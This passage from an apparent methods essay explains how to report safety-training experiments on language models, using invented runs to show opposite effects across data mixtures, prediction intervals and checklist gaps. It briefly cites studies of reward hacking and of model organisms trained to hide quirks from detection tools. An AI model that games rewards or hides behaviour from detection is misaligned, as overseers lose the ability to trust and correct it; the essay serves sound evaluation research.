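The 16-fold rule assumes a small interaction, so it does not apply when the intervention helps in one mixture and harms in the other. If two simple effects have opposite signs, the difference between them is always more than twice the size of their equal-weight average. The interaction is therefore larger relative to its standard error than the average is, even though its standard error is twice as large. In the sixteen runs, the interaction of 30 points is 8.2 times its standard error of 3.65, while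 the average of −5 is 2.7 times its own. So when the true effects have opposite signs, a balanced experiment with two fixed mixtures that is large enough to detect the average effect is also large enough to detect the interaction.

To show that the sign changes, however, the lab needs good estimates of both simple effects. Each estimate uses half of the runs, so its standard error is about 1.4 times that of the average, or 2.6 points here. The 10-point harm in mixture B is nearly four standard errors. If the true harm were 3 points, the lab would need about 24 pairs in mixture B, instead of four, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

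## What to report

A lab could report the sixteen invented runs in one line: "The safety stage reduced misbehaviour by 5 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 9.5, p = 0.03)." The arithmetic is right, but a team that trains on mixture B might adopt the stage because of this line and end up with worse models. The lab already has the numbers that would prevent this, so reporting them takes no further training.

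### Weights, cells and runs

The line gives no weights, so readers can't know that the 5-point reduction applies only when two mixtures are used equally. Medical researchers face the same problem in factorial trials, which give each patient one treatment, another, both or neither. *Reporting of Factorial Randomized Trials Extension of the CONSORT 2010 Statement* (Kahan, Hall and colleagues, 2023) adapts CONSORT, a standard checklist for reporting randomised trials, to this design. Researchers should state whether "the effect of treatment A" means its effect without B, its effect with B or an average over the two. If it is an average, they should also state the proportions.

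Kahan and colleagues add that such an average usually doesn't reflect how doctors use the treatments, since a patient either takes B or doesn't, much as a training run uses one mixture or the other. They therefore also ask for the outcomes in each treatment group, which for the lab are the four cell means. These should come before the average, because a reader can compute any average from the cell means but can't recover them from an average.

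The lab should also publish the result of every run. A small table can hold all sixteen rates and show that misbehaviour rose in all four pairs in mixture B. It would also reveal whether the runs fall into two groups, as Choi and colleagues' hallucination detectors did. For a larger experiment, a file with one row per run can list the starting checkpoint, seed, mixture, checkpoint tested, number of prompts and number of bad answers. The file should include failed and excluded runs. It would settle discrepancies like the two success rates, 74% and 80%, that Africa and Mani give for one method.

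Publishing the runs should also appeal to people who dislike statistical rules, such as the machine learning researcher Ben Recht. The only mandate he supports in *Metascience of pull requests* (Recht, 2025) is stronger norms of openness about code, data and models. With a file of results, readers can choose their own weights and tests, and the lab doesn't have to adopt any particular method.

### Choices to make before seeing the results

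If a lab tests several checkpoints and then picks the best, it will on average exaggerate the effect. In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on five harmless datasets, with four settings for each combination, and tested every model after each of five epochs. Harmful answers generally became more common in the first two epochs and less common later. A study that stopped after two epochs could therefore reach a different conclusion from one that ran for all five.

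One recommendation is to choose training settings by how well the model learns its intended task. The last epoch usually had the highest task accuracy, so practitioners would be most likely to use that checkpoint. A lab that commits to such a rule can't choose a checkpoint because its safety score is flattering, but it can still publish results from the other checkpoints as exploratory.

The lab should also fix the test and the judge in advance. Some of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' models had learned to answer multiple-choice questions with a single letter, and they gave similar answers to harmful requests. Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier, labelled many of these meaningless replies unsafe. Someone who saw only the harmfulness rate would think the models had become less safe, when they had actually become less able to answer. The lab should choose the scale for the effect in advance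 as well. For yes-or-no outcomes, CONSORT recommends giving both absolute and relative effects.

Readers also need to know which factors the experiment covers. For the sixteen runs, the list is short:

| Factor | What the lab did | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention and mixture | Trained all four combinations | The data show how the two interact |
| Starting point | Used four in each mixture | The data show the spread between pairs |
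| Post-training randomness | Never repeated a run from the same starting point | Its effect is mixed up with that of the starting point |
| Model size and optimiser | Held both constant | The effect at other settings is unknown |
| Other mixtures | Trained on none | The result covers only A and B |

A report on a fractional design needs to list the combinations tested as well as the factors varied. A lab can vary every factor and still miss an important combination, such as Sengupta's finished recipe without its attention gate, and a list of factors alone would not show the omission.

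### When the interaction is not significant

Suppose the lab had trained only pairs A1, A4, B1 and B4. The simple effects would still be −20 and +10, and the interaction would still be 30 points. But with so few pairs, the interaction's 95% interval would run from −6.5 to 66.5, with a p-value of 0.07. Many researchers would write "there was no significant interaction" and report the average of −5. With all eight pairs, the same estimate has a narrower interval, from 21.1 to 38.9.

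Kahan, Juszczak and colleagues (2025), in *Guidance for protocol content and reporting of factorial randomised trials*, warn against taking a large p-value as evidence that there is no interaction, because most factorial trials can detect only very large ones. They ask for the estimated interaction with its interval, and give an example from a dental trial. Personalised advice on oral hygiene changed a measure of gum bleeding by −2.5 percentage points. The interaction between this advice and regular scaling and polishing was 1.7 points, with an interval from −3.8 to 7.3. The trial's report describes the interaction as neither statistically nor clinically significant. It also gives the interval, so readers can see that the data allow an interaction nearly three times the size of the advice's estimated effect, and can judge whether that would matter.

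Kahan and colleagues also advise against testing for an interaction first, then reporting the average if the test is not significant and the simple effects if it is. This procedure can bias the estimates and produce the wrong rate of false alarms even when there is no interaction. The lab should choose its headline comparison before seeing the data, and show the cells and the interaction whether or not the interaction is significant.

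### Prediction intervals

A confidence interval for the mean describes what would happen on average over many runs. Someone about to train one model needs a prediction interval, which is a range expected to contain the effect in one new run. If $n$ pairs have a mean change $\bar{d}$ and a standard deviation $s$, the two intervals are

$$\text{confidence: } \bar{d} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{prediction: } \bar{d} \pm t\,s\sqrt{1+\frac{1}{n}}$$

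The multiplier $t$ depends on the number of pairs. Each mixture has four pairs, so $t$ is 3.18 for a 95% interval. The standard deviation in each mixture is 5.16 points.

| Mixture | Mean change | 95% interval for the mean | 95% interval for one new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −20 | −28.2 to −11.8 | −38.4 to −1.6 |
| B | +10 | 1.8 to 18.2 | −8.4 to 28.4 |

The lab can be fairly confident that the stage does harm on average in mixture B, but it can't rule out an improvement in the next pair. Training more pairs would shrink the confidence interval towards a single point, but the prediction interval would stop shrinking at about 10 points either side of the mean, because new runs would still differ from one another.

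Misbehaviour rose in all four pairs in B. The interval extends down to −8.4 mainly because four pairs give a poor estimate of the spread, so the −8.4 does not show that the stage sometimes helps in B. If the lab knew the true standard deviation was 5.16, the multiplier would be 1.96 and the interval would be −1.3 to 21.3. A probability makes this easier to see. Under the same assumptions as the table, the next pair in B has about a 9% chance of showing an improvement, and the next pair in A has about a 2% chance of showing harm.

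Medical researchers have argued over prediction intervals in meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies. A prediction interval gives the range of true effects to expect in new, similar studies. *Plea for routinely presenting prediction intervals in meta-analysis* (IntHout, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of steroids for nasal polyps. Across seven trials, the average effect on symptom scores was −0.51 standard deviations, where a negative number means improvement, with a confidence interval from −0.96 to −0.07. The prediction interval ran from −1.60 to 0.58, and the estimated chance that the drugs would have no effect or do harm in a new setting was 14.7%.

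Among 479 meta-analyses that had found a statistically significant effect and some variation between studies, 72.4% had a prediction interval that included zero. In 20.3%, the interval also included an effect as large as the average but in the opposite direction.

IntHout and colleagues read the 72.4% as a sign that many treatments have no effect or do harm in some settings, which is too strong for the small meta-analyses. Among meta-analyses whose interval included zero, fewer than a fifth of those with at most six studies contained even one study with an effect in the opposite direction, compared with 77% of the larger ones. With few studies, as with four pairs of runs, an interval that crosses zero often does so because the spread is poorly known.

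(The meta-analytic interval is for the true effect in a new setting, whereas the intervals for the sixteen runs are for the change a lab would measure in a new pair, which includes noise from the test. If each model answered 1,000 prompts, removing that noise would narrow the interval in B only slightly, to about −7.2 to 27.2.)

### What four runs can say about the spread

The prediction intervals assume that the changes follow a normal distribution, and four values are too few to check this. The lower limit in mixture A, a fall of 38.4 points, looks doubtful. A fall that large would leave an average untreated model in A with almost no misbehaviour, and A4, which started at 38%, couldn't fall that far.

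Runs that split into two groups are a more serious problem. In Choi and colleagues' experiment, 12 of 59 runs collapsed. Someone who had trained only four would have had about a 40% chance of seeing no collapse. In that case, the four scores would probably have been close together, giving a narrow prediction interval that missed about a fifth of future runs.

Even when effects are normally distributed, a 95% prediction interval contains 95% of the true effects only on average. Mátrai, Kói and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the properties of the prediction interval in random-effects meta-analysis*, simulated meta-analyses of 3 to 100 studies. In one case with five studies, about 60% of the intervals from the method with the best average coverage contained more than 99% of the true effects. A few contained only 20% to 60% of them, which brought the average down to about 95%. A reader can't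 tell which kind of interval a single paper reports.

*Response to commentary on "pembrolizumab in gestational trophoblastic neoplasia"* (2025), a reply to critics of a cancer meta-analysis, argues for leaving prediction intervals out because they are often poorly estimated with fewer than ten studies. In that meta-analysis, one could have run from nearly 0% to 100%, which might only confuse readers. This is a good reason not to take the exact limits seriously, but reporting only the interval for the mean gives readers no information about the next case, and many will use that narrower interval to predict it anyway.

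The lab can also give a range that doesn't assume a normal distribution. If the next pair in B comes from the same process as the first four, its change is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to fifth among the five, so it has a 3-in-5 chance of falling between the lowest and highest changes so far, +4 and +16. The lab would need 39 pairs for the observed range to have a 95% chance of containing the next change. "Four pairs, all between +4 and +16" is accurate and harder to misread than −8.4 to 28.4, but the best report gives both.

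Siemens, Borenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond prediction intervals in meta-analysis*, propose also reporting the proportion of similar studies in which to expect a benefit or harm large enough to matter. A lab could do the same with its own threshold. Suppose the safety stage is worth running only when it lowers misbehaviour by at least 5 points. In mixture A, the chance that it does so in the next pair is about 96%.

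The lab has to label whichever interval it plots. According to *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, the error bars that AI companies publish are mostly standard errors. In mixture B, a bar of one standard error either side of the mean would run from 7.4 to 12.6. With four pairs, such a bar has only about a 61% chance of containing the true mean, but many readers will assume the chance is 95%.

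### A results paragraph for the sixteen runs

The one-line report was:

> The safety stage reduced misbehaviour by 5 points (95% confidence interval 0.5 to 9.5, p = 0.03).

The lab could replace it with this paragraph and table:

> The safety stage lowered misbehaviour from 40% to 20% in mixture A (change −20 points, 95% confidence interval −28.2 to −11.8) and raised it from 30% to 40% in mixture B (+10 points, 1.8 to 18.2). The two changes differ by 30 points (21.1 to 38.9). The lab trained four matched pairs of models on each mixture and tested each model on 1,000 prompts at the last checkpoint, as planned before training. Every pair changed in the same direction as its mixture's average. A lab that uses the mixtures equally should expect an average change of −5 points (−9.5 to −0.5), and one that uses A for 80% of its runs should expect −14 (−19.2 to −8.8). The prediction intervals assume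 normally distributed changes, and four pairs per mixture are too few to confirm this. The lab used one model size and two mixtures, so the results may not apply to others. It did not repeat post-training from any starting point, so it cannot tell how much of the spread between pairs comes from the starting points.

| | Mixture A | Mixture B | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of runs | 4 | 4 | 8 |
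| Misbehaviour without the stage | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Misbehaviour with the stage | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| Mean change (95% confidence interval) | −20 (−28.2 to −11.8) | +10 (1.8 to 18.2) | −5 (−9.5 to −0.5) |
| Change in each pair | −26, −22, −18, −14 | +4, +8, +12, +16 | – |
| 95% prediction interval, one new pair | −38.4 to −1.6 | −8.4 to 28.4 | – |

The intervals for each mixture use only that mixture's four pairs, and the intervals for the interaction and the averages pool the spread from both mixtures. The last column has no prediction interval because a new run will use either A or B, and a single range covering both would mostly contain changes that are unlikely with either.

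The paragraph starts with a one-sentence message that a busy reader can remember in place of "reduced misbehaviour by 5 points", even if they forget the table. The result looks complicated in the table only because the stage has opposite effects in the two mixtures. If the simple effects had been −6 and −4, the first sentence could have given the average and the table could have gone in an appendix.

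The objection is stronger for experiments with many factors. Kahan and colleagues concede in their 2025 guidance that a trial with six two-level factors has 64 groups, and that reporting a separate result for each may be neither feasible nor meaningful. Researchers then have to combine groups, and the resulting averages can again hide differences. A reasonable compromise is to print the simple effects for the largest interactions and for any setting that readers are likely to use, and to put the results for all 64 groups in a file.

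### What conference checklists require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, asks authors in its 2026 checklist whether they report error bars or other information about statistical significance. Authors should state what variation the error bars capture, how they calculated them, what they assumed and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error. They should also consider how far their claims extend if they tested on only a few datasets or did only a few runs.

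ACL Rolling Review's *Responsible NLP Research checklist*, for papers on language processing, requires authors to make clear whether a result comes from a single run, the best of several or their average. It also asks how they selected the model and what their search for good settings found, including disappointing results. The 2023 version of AAAI's *Reproducibility Checklist* asks for the number of runs behind each result and for measures of variation, not just an average or median. For 2026, IJCAI, another AI conference, asks how many values authors tried for each training setting and how they chose the final one.

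| What a reader needs | CONSORT extension | NeurIPS 2026 | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights behind an average effect | Yes | Not requested | Not requested |
| Results for every cell | Yes | Not requested | Not requested |
| Interaction with its interval | Yes | Not requested | Not requested |
| Sources of variation in the error bars | Not requested | Yes | Partly |
| Whether a result is one run, the best or a mean | Not requested | Not explicitly | Yes |
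| Prediction interval | Not requested | Not requested | Not requested |

The one-line report could meet the NeurIPS requirement for error bars if the lab added a sentence on how it calculated the interval. The conference checklists cover noise between runs well, but none of their questions would reveal that the effects in the two mixtures are opposite. The CONSORT extension has an item that would, because its designers wrote it for experiments with several factors. A conference could fix most of this problem by adding one question, asking authors who report an average over several settings to give the result for each setting and the weights.

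Recht would probably object to another question. In *Standard error of what now* (2025), he recalls that the 2021 NeurIPS checklist had a single line about error bars. He finds that line reasonable because it is useful to know whether a result is stable or varies wildly, but he objects to the statistical rules that organisers have added since 2023. The sixteen runs partly support him, because more detail about the interval around −5 would not help anyone who trains on mixture B. Requesting the cell means is different, however, because authors would supply data and still choose their own statistics.

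### Two recommendations from 2026

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) distinguishes noise that shrinks with more data from the effects of choices a researcher makes once, which adding test items does not reduce. In one example, three AI judges rated 141 answers for safety. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance, while the wording of their instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. A researcher who used only one judge could rate thousands of answers and get a very narrow interval around a figure that another judge would not reproduce. Unless the researcher averages over several options, Messing therefore recommends reporting the estimate together with how much it depends on such choices.

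His experiments concern evaluation, but the same advice suits training. For the sixteen runs, the lab could report that the average effect is −5 points with equal weights, −14 with 80% of the weight on mixture A, and +4 with 20% on A. It should also check how sensitive each simple effect is to the choice of checkpoint, because the average barely changes between checkpoints while the effect on mixture B turns from a benefit into a harm.

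The other recommendation is not to treat the result from a single model organism as meaningful on its own. Model organisms are models that researchers train to have a known flaw so that they can test methods for finding it. The recommendation comes from interpretability researchers who trained 54 of them in 2026 with harmless quirks, such as a fixation on submarines. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that the quirk appeared about equally often. How easily the detection tools found a quirk still varied widely with the training method, and the methods that hid one quirk best were often not the best at hiding another.

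In a check on one of the quirks, changing the order of the training data mattered much less than changing the training method. Training the same model organism with ten seeds could therefore give a narrow interval that applies to only one way of making it. Someone testing a detection tool, or an intervention against misalignment, learns more from several model organisms made in different ways, with a separate result for each.

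### What a single run can support

The most common objection to all this is that it takes too much compute. Each of Tice and colleagues' pretraining runs took about 20,000 GPU-hours, and nobody will train a frontier model eight times to get an error bar. NeurIPS accepts this objection and lets authors omit error bars that would require too much compute, as it did in 2022.

Full replication is impractical at the largest scale, but much of a good report needs only one set of runs. A lab with one model in each arm can name the data mixture, fix the checkpoint, publish the rates and list the factors it did not vary. It can also repeat the post-training, which takes far less compute than pretraining. The repeats would show whether results vary between post-training runs, but not how the effect depends on the base model.

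Partial replication can also achieve most of the reduction in standard error. In Messing's safety example, using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Running every combination with eight repeats cost 120 times as much and reduced the error by only a further 5%.

A lab that can't repeat a run should limit its claim to the models it trained. Suppose it had trained only pair A1 and tested each model on 1,000 prompts. Misbehaviour fell by 26 percentage points, from 42% to 16%, and the 95% confidence interval for the change is −29.8 to −22.2. That interval reflects only sampling error in the test, and it excludes −20, the average effect in mixture A. The lab can say that the treated model misbehaved much less than the untreated one, but not that the intervention lowers misbehaviour by 26 points in general or that it will work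 in the next run.

A single run is also enough to show that something can happen. For example, if one model passes every standard safety test but misbehaves when a prompt resembles its training data, then passing those tests does not guarantee good behaviour. Similarly, if one treated model gets worse by more than the noise in the test and in training, then the treatment can do harm.

Noise estimates from earlier work can sometimes help in judging whether a difference between two runs is due to chance. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, two independent runs have to differ by about $2.8\sigma$ before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate $\sigma$ at 4.4 points for accuracy in Greek, which gives a threshold of about 12 points, nearly twice the largest effect they found. The threshold is rough because their estimate came from only three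 runs.

NeurIPS 2026 has a "Concept & Feasibility" category for very original ideas that a single paper can't fully validate. It suits a single expensive run that shows an idea can work. NeurIPS also has a category for negative results, but a single run is much weaker evidence for a negative result. If one treated model is no better than one untreated model, the treatment may have failed, or chance may have hidden a real benefit.

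### Replicating at a smaller scale

A lab with enough compute for only one large run can often do dozens of small ones. It can use them to check whether seeds split into two groups, find which interactions are large, and choose which combinations to include in the large experiment. The small runs are most convincing when the effect has the same sign and roughly the same size at several small scales and then in the large run.

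Model size can also change the intervention's effect. In Vishnubhotla and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning made only the one-billion-parameter model more harmful on average. At the last epoch, both eight-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before, and a four-billion-parameter model had improved. A lab that had replicated only on the smallest model might have precisely estimated a problem that its larger models didn't have. These models also differ in family and version, so size may not be the only reason. Africa and Mani, by contrast, found training methods that reduced reward hacking in smaller models but increased it in the few 70-billion-parameter runs.

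An effect measured after one amount of training may also not hold after another. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the benefit of safety text almost disappeared when the model had already trained on far more text. Repeating the smaller-scale experiment many times would have made its estimate more precise, but no better at predicting the effect at the larger scale.

Results from small models should have their own rows in the table, next to the large run. Pooling all the runs would give most of the weight to the small models, because they take less compute to train and so usually have more runs. If the lab has results at three or four sizes, it should report the effect at each, so that readers can see whether the effect is growing, shrinking or about to change sign before they apply it to a model larger than any in the experiment.
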